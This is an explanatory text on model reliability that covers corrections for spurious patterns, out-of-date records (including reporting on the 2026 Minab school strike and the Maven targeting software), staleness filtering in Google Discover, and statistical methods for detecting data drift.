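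In a 2026 reproducibility study, Delzer and Bender tested how well correction methods work when exceptions are scarce. They used nine image datasets, including faces, breast tissue and ovarian follicles. In eight of these, each rare group had only eight training images and two validation images. They trained a faulty network on each dataset and then applied five correction methods, which did not include IRM. Two of the methods, P-ClArC and RR-ClArC, first find the direction in the network's internal activity that corresponds to the cue. P-ClArC then removes that component from the activity in every case, while RR-ClArC trains the network further with a penalty for sensitivity to it.

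The table gives the mean accuracy over the nine datasets, with correct group labels for every method that needs them.

| Correction | Average of the groups | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.7% | 22.3% |
| Last-layer retraining | 68.8% | 35.8% |
| Group DRO | 71.3% | 48.4% |
| P-ClArC | 75.2% | 47.9% |
| RR-ClArC | 78.9% | 60.5% |
| CFKD | 84.1% | 63.4% |

CFKD had the highest group average on six of the nine datasets. But on one version of the breast tissue data, it left the group average unchanged and lowered the worst group's score from 42.1% to 36.2%, and the researchers could not work out why. Group DRO and P-ClArC made smaller gains but improved the group average on all nine datasets.

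The comparison favoured CFKD because the researchers replaced the human expert with a second network trained on balanced data, which included many more exceptions. Both researchers had also co-written earlier papers on CFKD. Last-layer retraining was at a disadvantage because it usually had only 32 images, and the network had already memorised most of them. On the follicle data, with 93 images per group, it raised the group average from 72.5% to 82.7%, close to CFKD's 83.9%. The study is therefore stronger evidence that eight exceptions per group are too few for last-layer retraining than that CFKD is the best method in general.

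Delzer and Bender also repeated the tests with group labels from spectral relevance analysis, the method that sorts heat maps into clusters. They got usable labels for only five of the nine datasets, and usually had to draw the clusters by hand. Wrong labels could make a correction harmful. On the follicle data, RR-ClArC's group average fell from 79.8% with correct labels to 68.8% with wrong ones, lower than with no correction.

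Two validation images per rare group are also too few to choose between settings. A model that is right about a rare group half the time has a one in four chance of getting both images right. If the builders try 20 settings that are all this poor, about five will get both images right. The builders would probably gain more from collecting or creating further exceptions than from trying more settings.

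### Whether to remove the pattern at all

The argument for always removing a spurious pattern is that nobody knows how the future will differ from the past, and that the possible loss from keeping the pattern is larger than the possible gain. In the opening example, relying on darkness instead of hazards reduces the error by 5 percentage points if nothing changes. It increases the error by 40 points if darkness stops being informative, and by 90 if the link reverses completely. Arjovsky and colleagues extend this reasoning to arbitrarily large changes. In their example with a cause X₁ and an effect X₂, only the rule that uses the cause alone has an error that stays finite however X₂ changes.

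But few systems will meet every possible change, and removing a cue that still works lowers accuracy. Group DRO lowered average accuracy on Waterbirds by 3.5 points, or 35 more mistakes per 1,000 images with the same mix of groups. Kirichenko and colleagues' method lowered average accuracy on CelebA from 95.3% to 91.3%, although it raised worst-group accuracy from 46.9% to 88.3%. If these images were patients, those newly misclassified would have a fair complaint despite the gain for the worst group.

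The correction can also go too far. Sagawa and colleagues tried an adjustment that gives small groups extra priority. When they set it too high, the model did better on waterbirds on land but worse on larger groups, such as landbirds on land. In one of Delzer and Bender's tests, last-layer retraining gave one of the largest groups in the training data the lowest accuracy.

A more basic objection is that the feature may be standing in for an unmeasured cause, which Zuo and Wang illustrate with two causes, C₁ and C₂, and a feature X that depends on both:

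Y = C₁ + C₂ + noise

X = C₁ − C₂ + noise

In the city, Y could be a building's fire risk, C₁ the state of the wiring inside its walls, C₂ the share of its flats that are empty, and X the number of reports of flickering lights. Empty flats raise the risk but produce fewer reports. Nobody can see the wiring, so the model's builders have only C₂ and X.

If the causes and the noise terms each have a variance of 1, predicting Y from C₂ alone gives a mean squared error of 2. The best rule with both features is Ŷ = 1.5C₂ + 0.5X, which lowers the error to 1.5. If a new reporting app then adds random errors with variance v to X, that rule's mean squared error rises to 1.5 + 0.25v. This exceeds 2 when v is greater than 2, so the city should drop X only then.

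Zuo and Wang's method, environment-adaptive covariate selection, learns when to keep such a feature. In its simpler version, it works as follows:

1. The builders combine the data from all training environments and fit a separate model for each set of features they might use.
2. They measure the error of each model in each environment.
3. They summarise the features in each environment, for example by their averages, spreads and correlations, without using the outcomes.
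4. They train a selector to choose a model, or a weighted mixture of models, from the summary.

In a new environment, the software computes the summary from the incoming cases and chooses a model before anyone knows the outcomes. If the reports of flickering lights have become erratic, their spread will be larger and their correlation with empty flats will be weaker, and the selector can switch to the model that doesn't use those reports.

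The adaptive method's gains on real data were modest. On bicycle hire in Washington, with each of 730 days as an environment, its mean squared error was 33.78, compared with 35.08 for an ordinary model that used all four weather features. A method that accepts only invariant features had an error of 47.44, because it found no set of features with a stable link and so ignored the weather. A more flexible model that adjusted every weight to the day's summary did best, with 30.37. On census incomes in the US states and Puerto Rico, the adaptive method's error was 0.6140 and the ordinary model's was 0.6165, a negligible difference.

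The selector can learn to drop a feature only if the feature's link broke in some of the training environments. Even then, different changes can look the same. Suppose the number of reports varies more from building to building in a new district. The wiring may vary more there, which makes the reports more useful, or the app may be producing random errors, which makes them less useful. Zuo and Wang prove that the features can have the same distribution in both situations, so no rule that uses only the features can choose correctly in both. The city would have to inspect some wiring or find out how the app works.

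All these methods depend on assumptions about how future cases will differ from past ones.

| Method | What the builders need | What has to be true of future cases |
|---|---|---|
| Group reweighting | A group label for every training case | The groups are about as common as the weights imply, and cases within each group resemble past ones |
| Group DRO | A group label for every training case | The mix of groups may change in any way, but no new kind of group appears |
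| Last-layer retraining | A small set of cases with equal groups | As for reweighting, and the features the network has already learned still predict the outcome |
| IRM | The environment of every training case | Links that held in all the training environments continue to hold |
| Data augmentation | A way to edit the cue, or an expert to judge edited cases | The edited cues are the ones that change |
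| Hand-editing | A readable model and an expert | The expert has correctly judged which patterns will fail |
| Environment-adaptive selection | Many training environments, and a batch of new cases | Changes that make a feature unreliable can be recognised from the features alone |

Before choosing a method, the builders should ask why the link exists. The city has no reason to keep the link between darkness and fire, because the night photographs were taken after the fires it wants to predict. The reports of flickering lights are worth keeping as long as the city continues to check them against what inspectors find in the walls.

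## Records that have gone out of date

A model that has learned only genuine patterns can still rank a case wrongly if the case's record is out of date, as with the converted warehouse in the invented city. Newer training data can correct a model whose learned relations no longer match the world, but it can't correct an outdated record.

Imagine a perfect model that gives every kind of building its true yearly chance of a fire, 2% for a warehouse and 12% for a block of flats. For the converted warehouse by the canal, it returns 2%. If five of the 50 buildings listed as warehouses are now flats, the average chance of a fire in that group is

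(45 × 2% + 5 × 12%) / 50 = 3%

and a model retrained on enough of these records will learn 3%. That is too high for the 45 real warehouses and only a quarter of the true figure for the five blocks of flats.

### The three times of a fact

Three times matter for any stored fact: the period in which it was true, the date when somebody observed it, and the date when somebody entered it. The canal building might have this history:

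| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2019 | An inspector sees that the building is a warehouse |
| September 2019 | A clerk enters the inspector's report |
| March 2024 | The owner converts the building to flats |
| January 2026 | A clerk corrects the owner's phone number |

Many databases keep a single "last updated" field, which here would show January 2026. A fire chief would think the record was recent, although nobody has reported on the building's use since May 2019. That date also changes when a reviewer finds nothing missing from the file and confirms it without looking at the building. A confirmation should change the observation date only if it rests on new evidence, such as a visit or a dated photograph.

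When the city learns of the conversion, the clerk should close the old entry ("warehouse, until March 2024") and add a new one instead of overwriting it. The city can then see what the software had on file when it produced any past score. The entry dates also help prevent leakage. If the city learned of the conversion only because the flats burned, a training set with the corrected record would give the model a fact that nobody had entered before the fire.

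### The strike on the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war between the United States and Iran, a Tomahawk cruise missile hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that the school stood less than 100 yards from an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps naval base. The school building was once part of the base. Satellite images from 2013 show a single compound, and images from 2016 show a fence and a separate entrance for the school.

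Counts of the dead from the school strike in Iran differ. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 teachers were killed, while Amnesty International counted 156 dead, including 120 children, according to Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*. Human Rights Watch (2026) notes that Iranian authorities told the New York Times that at least 175 people died. Bloomberg reported more than 150 deaths, including at least 123 children, in *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, published by The Straits Times.

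Most of what is public about the cause comes from unnamed officials. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, drew up the coordinates from outdated information supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency, according to KSL's *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence*. The military's main target database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and relies heavily on manual entry. Its replacement is years behind schedule. In 2019 an analyst noticed that the site had changed and recorded this in a digital tool that was not linked to the target database. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times investigation, adds that staff reviewed the building several times without updating its entry. In a letter to the defence secretary, Senator Tim Kaine wrote that the school "continued to be revalidated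 as a legitimate military target" (Kaine (2026)). If so, the entry had recent review dates even though its information was years old.

The target records had no expiry date that required analysts to review them. Once a building is in the database, analysts might not review it until commanders consider striking it, a former senior defence official said, according to Reader Supported News' *Trump Relied on Unverified Intelligence to Blame Iran for Deadly School Strike*. When commanders did consider strikes, analysts had to update thousands of records in a hurry. They began with mobile targets and the sites that most threatened US forces, and left fixed sites until later. The record for the base beside the school was more than ten years old when the war began, according to Harici's *Senior US military officers ignored system alerts on obsolete targets* (2026), an account of a CNN report.

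CNN's sources said that the target-development software marked some intelligence as years out of date and in need of re-verification, and that a senior officer had to approve any target that relied on it before the target could join the strike list. Senior commanders gave that approval anyway. Cohen reports in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence* that two of the sources attributed this to "expediency" and said that it directly contributed to the strike on the school. Human Rights Watch points out that the customary laws of war require an attacker to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military.

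The age of the data may not be the whole explanation. The Decoder also cites a New York Times report that the imagery used was seven years old. The fence and the separate entrance were visible by 2016, so images from about 2019 should have shown them. If that report is right, somebody misread the images or trusted the old label without studying them.

### Who was to blame

The Maven Smart System, made by the American company Palantir, brought the targets together. It combines satellite images, surveillance and other intelligence, and helps planners to choose and rank targets. US and Israeli forces used it to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to O'Connor (2026) in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*. No public evidence shows that Maven picked the school by itself. If its data labelled the school as part of a naval base, Maven could put it on the list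 even if it ranked naval bases perfectly.

In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), former military officials blamed the strike on how people had maintained the data. The base was probably on a list that people had compiled over decades, and an internet search could have revealed the school. Bloomberg later reported that Pentagon investigators had also found an over-reliance on AI. According to The New Indian Express's account of Bloomberg's investigation, some personnel had expected Maven to detect outdated intelligence. Palantir responded that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding deficiencies in it, and that no evidence shows its software was at fault.

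These accounts are compatible. Analysts failed to correct the record, and some users may then have relied on Maven for a check that Palantir did not consider part of its job. The failure to correct the record is better established, because every account includes it. Intelligence staff, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders all reviewed the target later in the process, but they had little reason to object because confidence in its military label stayed high. Central Command had cut its team for preventing civilian harm from ten people to one, and nobody from the team reviewed the site.

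Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have since made dozens of changes to the software. It can now re-examine the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is civilian. The military also uses more public information and has tightened its procedures for refreshing planned targets before a strike. But according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike*, Maven still cannot correct the authoritative database, so an error it finds stays there until a person removes it.

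The Pentagon has not released its report. Lawmakers cited by Cohen say Central Command received a first version in April. In October, officials planned to hold the report until after the November midterm elections at the earliest. Late that month the Pentagon had still not named a cause, according to 72news.ru's *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии* (2026). Until the report appears, claims about the roles of the old record, the ignored warnings and the reliance on Maven all rest on what officials have told the press.

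### Safeguards from the record to the score

Maven's new checks happen shortly before a strike, but the Minab record had been wrong for about a decade. Other safeguards can start when someone first enters a fact.

The software should store an observation date with every fact and carry it through each calculation. If it calculates crowding from a 2025 count of residents and a 2011 floor plan, it should date the result 2011. It should also show the chief the dates of the facts that most affect the final score. It can find these facts by changing one at a time and rescoring the building. Changing "warehouse" to "flats" raises the canal building's risk from 2% to 12%, so the screen should show that somebody last observed the building's use in May 2019. The screen can leave out the date of an old phone number because the number doesn't affect the score.

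Expiry periods should depend on the type of fact. If a type of fact changes at a constant rate of λ a year, and facts do not change back, the chance that one is still true t years after the last observation is

P = e^(−λt)

The city can estimate λ by revisiting a random sample of buildings. If inspectors find that 28 of 200 have changed use in the five years since the last observation, λ is −ln(172/200) / 5, or about 0.03. The expiry period is then the time P takes to fall to the lowest level the city will accept. With invented rates for two other facts, the periods are:

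| Fact | Rate of change a year (λ) | Expiry if P must be at least 90% | Expiry if P must be at least 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of floors | 0.002 | 53 years | 5 years |
| Use of the building | 0.03 | 3.5 years | 4 months |
| Sprinklers in working order | 0.15 | 8 months | 3.5 weeks |

A fire department might accept records with 90% accuracy when deciding where to send an inspector. An army deciding which building to bomb could not, and would have to check its records far more often. Using one rate of change for a whole city is also crude, since a street of old warehouses beside a new tram line will change faster than the rest.

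Cross-checks against independent sources can catch a change before the expiry date. The canal building's use was last observed seven years ago, so P is about 81%. The city now searches for the address among household electricity accounts. If 80% of converted buildings appear there, but only 2% of real warehouses, a match lowers the chance that the building is still a warehouse to

(0.81 × 0.02) / (0.81 × 0.02 + 0.19 × 0.80) ≈ 10%

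and the absence of a match raises it to about 95%. A similar search might have worked in Minab, since Reuters found the school in Iranian business listings, as Albergotti mentions. Some targeting experts have proposed automatic checks against services such as Google Maps, with a person reviewing any mismatch.

The check should run on every record. The US military already had software that compares satellite images pixel by pixel, but human reviewers normally requested it only after noticing an anomaly. The sources also need to be independent. A property register that copies the fire department's entries will repeat their errors, just as separately written programs can share a mistake. When sources disagree, the software should refer the case to a person instead of changing the record automatically, because an enemy could list a weapons depot as a school.

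Between checks, the software can lower its confidence as a fact ages. For the canal building, before the search of electricity accounts, it would weigh the two possible uses:

0.81 × 2% + 0.19 × 12% ≈ 3.9%

The chief should see P as well as this risk, because a well-documented building with a moderate hazard could also have a risk of 3.9%. The right response to the doubt depends on the decision. It gives a fire department a reason to send an inspector, who will resolve it, but it gives an army a reason not to fire.

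Finally, the software can block an action that relies on an expired or contradicted fact. To lift the block, a person must enter a new observation or give a reason, which the software stores with the person's name and the date. For a strike, the block would keep the target off the list. For the city, it should stop the software from using the word "warehouse" as a reason to skip inspecting the canal building. Blocking the inspection would leave the error in place.

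### Superseded and decaying items in Google Discover

Google automatically blocks stale articles in Discover, a personalised feed with hundreds of millions of daily users. *Decomposing Staleness in Recommender Systems* (Bai, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter that treats supersession and decay separately. A newer article supersedes an older one when it makes the older news out of date, as the announcement of Queen Elizabeth's death did to a bulletin that she was under medical supervision. An article decays when it loses value without a successor, as a guide to tonight's meteor shower does by morning. A fixed age limit handles both badly, because a limit short enough to block stale articles also removes articles that stay useful for years. A system that waits for clicks to fall has to show people stale articles before it can detect them.

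To detect supersession, a language model compares each article with newer ones on the same topic. If any of these makes the older article stale, the filter removes it. To detect decay, another model predicts from an article's text, images and video how soon readers will lose interest. It estimates

visits up to age τ / visits in the first 30 days

at seven ages between 12 hours and 14 days. The filter removes the article once it passes an age at which the predicted share is at least 90%.

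Bai and colleagues tested the filter by comparing users with and without it. Among articles that lost views because of the filter, human raters judged 11.2% to be stale, compared with 4.3% of those that gained views. A mixture of age limits and click thresholds produced figures of 4.1% and 4.0%, which is no measurable difference. Over two years, users' reports of stale articles fell by 54.9%, with a larger fall for supersession (64.0%) than for decay (34.4%). The two-year figure has no control group and covers several model upgrades, so the comparison between users is better evidence that the filter works.

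The filter also wrongly blocks many articles. In a test on 550 pairs of articles, half of which contained an older article that the newer one had superseded, the language model caught 95% of the stale articles, and 83.5% of its flags were correct, so it wrongly flagged about 19% of the pairs in which the older article was still good. If only one pair in ten contained a superseded article, nearly two in three flags would be wrong at the same error rates. Google can tolerate these errors because a reader who misses a good article loses little.

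Both ideas also apply to stored facts, though Discover predicts when readers will lose interest and an expiry period estimates when a fact may have stopped being true. The analyst's 2019 note superseded the military label on the school in Minab, but no software could compare the two while the note was in a separate tool. An expiry period would still have flagged the label, because it doesn't depend on newer information.

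### A warning or a block

Blocks cost time, and most of them may fall on records that are still correct. Let q be the share of blocked records that contain a serious error, H the harm that a check would prevent in each of those cases, and C the cost of checking one record, including the delay. A block is worth having if

q × H > C

so if one blocked record in 50 is seriously wrong, the harm has to be more than 50 times the cost of a check. That is a demanding test for a misplaced fire inspection, but an easy one for a missile strike on a building that might be a school.

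A warning leaves the choice to the user. If people heed one warning in ten, at random, they get a tenth of the benefit of a block and a tenth of its drawbacks. A warning does better than a block only when people can tell which warnings matter. A doctor can often tell by asking the patient whether an old entry is still right. Commanders who had to approve more than 1,000 targets in a few days had no comparable way to check. The rule in Minab was nominally stronger than a warning because it required a senior officer's approval, but such a rule protects civilians little better than a warning if officers can give approval for the sake of speed.

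A wartime block would have stopped many targets at once, but mainly fixed sites, many of which could have waited. Delay is riskier with mobile targets, since a missile launcher can move or fire while analysts check its record. However, analysts had mostly refreshed the records of mobile and high-threat targets before the first strikes, according to Antena 3's *Culisele atacului american*, another account of CNN's report. Some delays might have deprived the attackers of surprise, a real military disadvantage but one that is hard to weigh against the lives of a school full of children.

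People who meet too many false blocks will start lifting them out of habit and giving a stock phrase as the required reason. The software should block a case only when the doubtful fact could change the decision, and managers should track how often people lift blocks and how often a check finds an error. The organisation also needs enough staff to do the checks before an emergency. These staff should start with the records where the chance of an error multiplied by the harm it could do is largest. By that measure, a ten-year-old entry for a building on the edge of a town would have ranked well above many of the records that Central Command's analysts refreshed first.

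## How to detect that data have drifted since training

A city's model can become outdated even if every record is current, because the relation between the records and the danger they are used to predict may change after training. The software keeps producing scores as before, so someone has to check for the change.

If x stands for a case's features and y for its outcome, their joint distribution splits in two ways:

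P(x, y) = P(x) P(y | x) = P(y) P(x | y)

Statisticians name three kinds of drift after the part that changes:

- In covariate shift, P(x) changes and P(y | x) does not. Developers put up dozens of towers in the invented city, and these burn as often as towers always did.
- In label shift, P(y) changes and P(x | y) does not. A freezing winter brings more fires, but in the same kinds of building as before.
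- In concept drift, P(y | x) changes. Tenants start charging scooter batteries in hallways, and buildings whose records look the same as last year now burn more often.

Label shift also changes the risk of a given building, but it multiplies every building's odds by the same factor. If the share of buildings that burn in a year rises from 12% to 20%, that factor is about 1.83. A 30% risk becomes 44%, and a 10% risk becomes 17%. The order stays the same, so a fire department that inspects the 50 riskiest buildings can keep using the old scores. But a department that inspects every building above 25% would miss buildings that the model still scores at 16% to 24%, even though their actual risk is now above 25%.

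### Detectors that need no outcomes

The city knows a building's features at once but may wait months for the outcome, so many detectors look only at features. A two-sample test compares recent cases with a reference set from the training data:

1. The software computes a number that measures how much the two sets differ. For a single feature this can be the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic, which is the largest gap between the shares of the two sets that lie below any given value.
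2. It pools the cases, shuffles them, splits them into two sets of the original sizes and computes the number again. It does this thousands of times.
3. It raises an alarm if the real difference is larger than 95% of the shuffled ones.

Each test has a 5% false-alarm rate by design, so a city that tests 20 independent features has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm in each round. Dividing the 5% among the tests fixes this but makes each test less sensitive. Small samples also reduce sensitivity. If the city compares the brightness of this month's 50 photographs with 1,000 in the archive, the gap has to reach about 20 percentage points to trigger an alarm.

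A model's own predictions can reveal label shift, as Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018) showed in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*. Suppose that on held-out data the city's model flags 60% of the buildings that burn and 10% of the others. If q is the share of buildings that will burn, the share it flags is

flagged = 0.6q + 0.1(1 − q)

and therefore

q = (flagged − 0.1) / (0.6 − 0.1)

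When q, the share of buildings that burn, is 12%, the model flags 16% of buildings. If it now flags 20%, q has probably risen to 20%. With more than two outcomes, the same calculation uses the confusion matrix, a table of how often the model gives each answer for each true outcome. The matrix must be invertible. The model needn't be accurate, but the estimate is less precise if the model distinguishes poorly between outcomes. With 1,000 buildings, the standard error of q is about 2.5 percentage points for this model, but about 20 points for one that flags 15% of the buildings that burn and 10% of the others.

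The method relies on P(x | y) staying the same. If a new camera takes darker photographs and the model flags more buildings as a result, the formula will show a rise in fires that has not happened.

### Detectors that watch the errors

Suppose inspectors visit 50 buildings a month, and the model is normally wrong about 10% of them when it predicts whether they will find a serious hazard. Then the error rate rises to 15%. The standard error of one month's rate is

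√(0.10 × 0.90 / 50) ≈ 0.042

so a rise of 0.05 is only about 1.2 standard errors. The expected gap grows with the square root of the number of months and reaches two standard errors after about three. Even then, the city has only an even chance of seeing a gap that large. For a 90% chance it needs about 450 inspections, or nine months.

A simple rule is to raise an alarm in any month with ten or more errors, which is just over two standard errors above the usual five. If nothing has changed, that happens in 2.4% of months. Over a year, the chance of at least one false alarm is 26%.

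A cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, carries evidence over from month to month. If Xₜ is the number of errors in month t, the software computes

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + Xₜ − 6)

and raises an alarm when S reaches a limit, here 6. The number subtracted lies between the 5 errors expected before the drift and the 7.5 expected after it. Monthly counts of 5, 8, 7 and 9 give sums of 0, 2, 3 and 6, so the alarm comes in the fourth month, although no single month had ten errors.

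The Page-Hinkley test is a close relative for users who don't know the normal error rate. It compares each new result with the average of all results so far:

mₜ = Σ (xᵢ − x̄ᵢ − δ)

Here xᵢ is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, x̄ᵢ is the average up to that point, and δ is a small allowance. The test raises an alarm when m rises more than a set threshold above its lowest value. The false alarm rate and the delay both depend on δ and the threshold, which users usually choose by simulation, so there is no general figure for either. The test can miss a slow rise in errors because the average rises too.

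ADWIN, short for adaptive windowing, keeps a window of recent results and tries every way of cutting it into an older and a newer part. If the two averages differ by more than

√( (1/2) (1/n₀ + 1/n₁) ln(4n/δ) )

it drops the older part. The two parts hold n₀ and n₁ results, n is their total, and δ limits the chance of a false alarm at each check. The window grows while nothing changes and shrinks after a change. This is convenient for a website that learns thousands of outcomes an hour, but the guarantee is expensive for a fire department.

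Sequential tests allow a user to check for drift after every case and still limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm. In the simplest one, the software starts with a score of 1 and raises an alarm if the score reaches 20. It multiplies the score by 0.15/0.10, or 1.5, after each error and by 0.85/0.90, or about 0.94, after each correct prediction. If the error rate is still 10%, the score stays the same on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. If the error rate has risen to 15%, the score tends to grow and typically reaches 20 after about 245 checked cases. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) develops related tests that make no assumption about the form of the drift.

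The table compares four of these rules for the city's rise from 10% to 15%.

| Rule | False alarms | Typical delay |
|---|---|---|
| Ten or more errors in a month | One every 41 months on average | 4.8 months |
| CUSUM with a limit of 6 | One every 56 months on average | 4.4 months |
| ADWIN with δ = 5% | At most a 5% chance at each check | More than four years |
| Betting test with a limit of 20 | At most a 5% chance ever | 5 months if the drift begins at once, 16 if it begins after a quiet year |

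The betting test is slow after a quiet year because the stake has shrunk to about a thousandth by then. The CUSUM avoids this by never falling below zero, but a CUSUM that runs for long enough is certain to raise a false alarm eventually. (Versions of ADWIN with a tighter threshold need less time, though still well over a year here.)

### When the outcomes come late

All these delays apply only if the city learns each outcome immediately. Inspectors find blocked stairwells on the day they visit, but a fire may come a year later or never. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of lenders, who may learn of a default only months after granting the loan. Lenders never learn some outcomes, such as whether the applicants they turned down would have repaid.

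Prati and de Faria (2026), in *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels*, propose counting each case according to the model's own probability until its outcome is known, so a building with a 30% risk counts as three tenths of a fire. In tests on real data, this recovered sensitivity in some settings but only partly corrected other measures. The estimate is only as good as the model's probabilities, which the drift may have made inaccurate.

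### Two cities with the same records

Imagine two copies of the city whose records match building for building and month for month. In the first, nothing has changed since training. In the second, tenants charge scooter batteries in hallways, which no record mentions, and the model's error rate has doubled. A detector that uses only features and scores receives the same numbers in both cities, so

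P(alarm | first city) = P(alarm | second city)

A detector with a 5% chance of a false alarm in the first city has a 5% chance of catching the drift in the second.

Leest and colleagues give a realistic example in which a music-streaming service predicts which subscribers will leave, partly from how much they listen. One month the recorded listening drops. People may really be listening less, in which case more of them will leave. Or the software may have failed to match some users to their listening records and filled in zeros, in which case those users are no more likely to leave than before.

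The researchers simulated both cases and used two standard methods to estimate the model's F1-score, which combines sensitivity with the share of flags that are correct. Importance weighting gives old cases with known outcomes more weight when they resemble the new ones. Its estimate was off by 0.01 when behaviour had changed and by 0.16 when the matching had failed. Optimal transport pairs new records with old ones and keeps the old outcomes. Its estimate was off by 0.41 when behaviour had changed and by 0.05 when the matching had failed. Each method works when its assumption about the cause is true, but nobody can tell from the features alone which assumption is true. When the matching had failed, simply assuming that performance had not changed gave an error of 0.09, smaller than the error from importance weighting.

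The two-cities argument rules out detecting such drift from features alone, so a city needs other information. Some of it is easy to collect. A log of failed matches would be enough in the streaming case, and the fire department could count calls about smoking batteries. People's reactions to the advice are another source, though an ambiguous one. In a trial of monitoring software for chest X-ray AI at two British hospital trusts, four doctors at one trust accepted the AI's findings about 70% of the time at first and over 80% by the tenth session. Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026), in *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, point out that without the true diagnoses, nobody can tell whether the doctors had learned when to trust the AI or had stopped checking it.

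The most dependable evidence of drift comes from auditing a random sample. The sample must be random because the city normally inspects the buildings its model scores highest, so it never sees the dangerous ones that score low. Suppose the chief reserves five of the 50 monthly inspections for buildings drawn at random from the rest. If the share with serious hazards rises from 5% to 10%, the expected gap takes about 15 months to reach two standard errors. The audit is therefore slow, and it leaves five fewer inspections a month for high-scoring buildings.

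A second model that predicts the first one's errors can stretch a small audit further:

estimated error rate = average predicted error over all cases + average of (actual − predicted error) over audited cases

If the second model predicts errors on 12% of all buildings, and the error rate among the audited buildings is 3 percentage points higher than it predicted for them, the estimated overall error rate is 15%. The audit corrects the second model's bias, and the large number of unaudited buildings reduces the noise. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) uses this idea in a sequential test that controls the false-alarm rate.

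A city that can't audit has to make assumptions about what kind of shift occurs. The label-shift formula assumes that buildings that burn now resemble those that burned in the past. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) describes a method that estimates the model's error on each live case, counts the cases above a threshold and raises an alarm when their share grows. This works if the cases that were hard for the model before the drift are still the hard ones afterwards. The method would catch an influx of buildings that the model has always handled badly, but it would miss the batteries because they change which buildings are hard to assess.

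### Alarms about changes that do no harm

Feature tests also raise alarms when nothing is wrong with the model. According to Leest and colleagues, measures of feature drift correlate only weakly with lost performance. A failure that blanks out a whole group of features may barely affect performance, while a short delay in updating one important feature may seriously reduce it.

Monitoring errors instead doesn't entirely solve this, because the error rate also depends on how common fires are. The model that flags 60% of the buildings that burn and 10% of the others has an error rate of 13.6% when 12% of buildings burn, and 16% when 20% burn. Yet it treats each kind of building just as it did before, and the share of its flags that are right rises from 45% to 60%. Prati and de Faria warn that such changes can trigger spurious alarms in detectors such as ADWIN. Their alternative separately tracks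 sensitivity and specificity, neither of which depends on how common fires are. In their tests, it raised no excess false alarms under label shift, unlike detectors based on the overall error rate.

Podkopaev and Ramdas let the user define harm. The user chooses a measure of loss and a tolerance, and the test raises an alarm only when there is strong evidence that the average loss has risen by more than the tolerance. Zheng, Wiberg and Zhu (2026), in *Deciding When to Decide*, object that a higher loss does not always call for a new decision. In their example, a police force has drawn a boundary between two districts to balance response times against officers' workload. If demand grows evenly across the city, every measure of performance gets worse, but the boundary is still in the best place. If demand moves to one corner, the force should redraw it. Their test, RADAR, therefore estimates

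Δ = E[cost of the current decision] − E[cost of the best available decision]

under present conditions, and raises an alarm when Δ exceeds a tolerance. Since outsiders seldom know how the planners traded response time against workload, the software first infers this from the original boundary, on the assumption that the boundary was the best one when they drew it.

This is close to the right test for a ranked list, because the fire chief needs to know whether a different 50 buildings would be a better choice. But RADAR compares only the available decisions. If fires double everywhere, the old list may still be the best one, and the test will then raise no alarm even though the city badly needs more inspectors.

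### Cases the training data never covered

A model can be unreliable for many live cases when nothing has drifted at all, because some kinds of case were always too rare for it to learn. Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, define a measure of this. If Nₙ(x) is the number of training cases of type x among n, and τ is the smallest number the builders consider enough, the blind-spot mass is

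Bₙ(τ) = Σ P(x), summed over every type with Nₙ(x) < τ

or the share of live cases that belong to types with too little training data. For types that never appeared in training (τ = 1), a method that Good and Turing devised gives a quick estimate, which is the number of types that appeared exactly once divided by n. Suppose the city sorts its 1,000 training buildings by use, height and decade of construction, and 80 types have a single building each. About 8% of new buildings will then be of a type the model has never met. If the model is right about 90% of the familiar buildings and 60% of the unfamiliar ones, its overall accuracy is 0.92 × 90% + 0.08 × 60%, or 87.6%.

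Pal and colleagues sorted 275 hospital admissions by main diagnosis and found that about 95% belonged to types with fewer than five cases. This is weak evidence about hospitals in general, because almost any 275 patients spread over so many diagnoses would give a similar figure. The result also depends on how finely the cases are sorted. With building data, for example, sorting by street number as well would leave every building in a type with fewer than five cases. A model also doesn't need five examples of every type, since what it learns from eight-floor and ten-floor buildings helps with nine-floor ones. The measure is most useful for comparing parts of the city under one fixed way of sorting, to decide where to collect more data.

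### What drift has done in hospitals

The University of Pennsylvania's health system uses a model that predicts which cancer patients will die within 180 days. When a patient's risk is 10% or more, the software prompts the doctor to discuss end-of-life wishes with the patient. During the COVID-19 pandemic the model got "seven percentage points worse at predicting who would die", according to KFF Health News' *Health care AI, intended to save money*.

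That figure, a fall of about seven points, probably understates the problem. In *Performance Drift in a Mortality Prediction Algorithm during the SARS-CoV-2 Pandemic* (Parikh, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), it refers to the share of appointments that the model flagged, which fell from 35.0% before the pandemic to 28.2% in the second half of 2020. Sensitivity fell much further, from 58.8% to 42.3%. When the researchers used a random appointment for each patient instead of the first, it fell from 71.5% to 59.8%. Parikh told KFF Health News that the tool failed hundreds of times to prompt a conversation.

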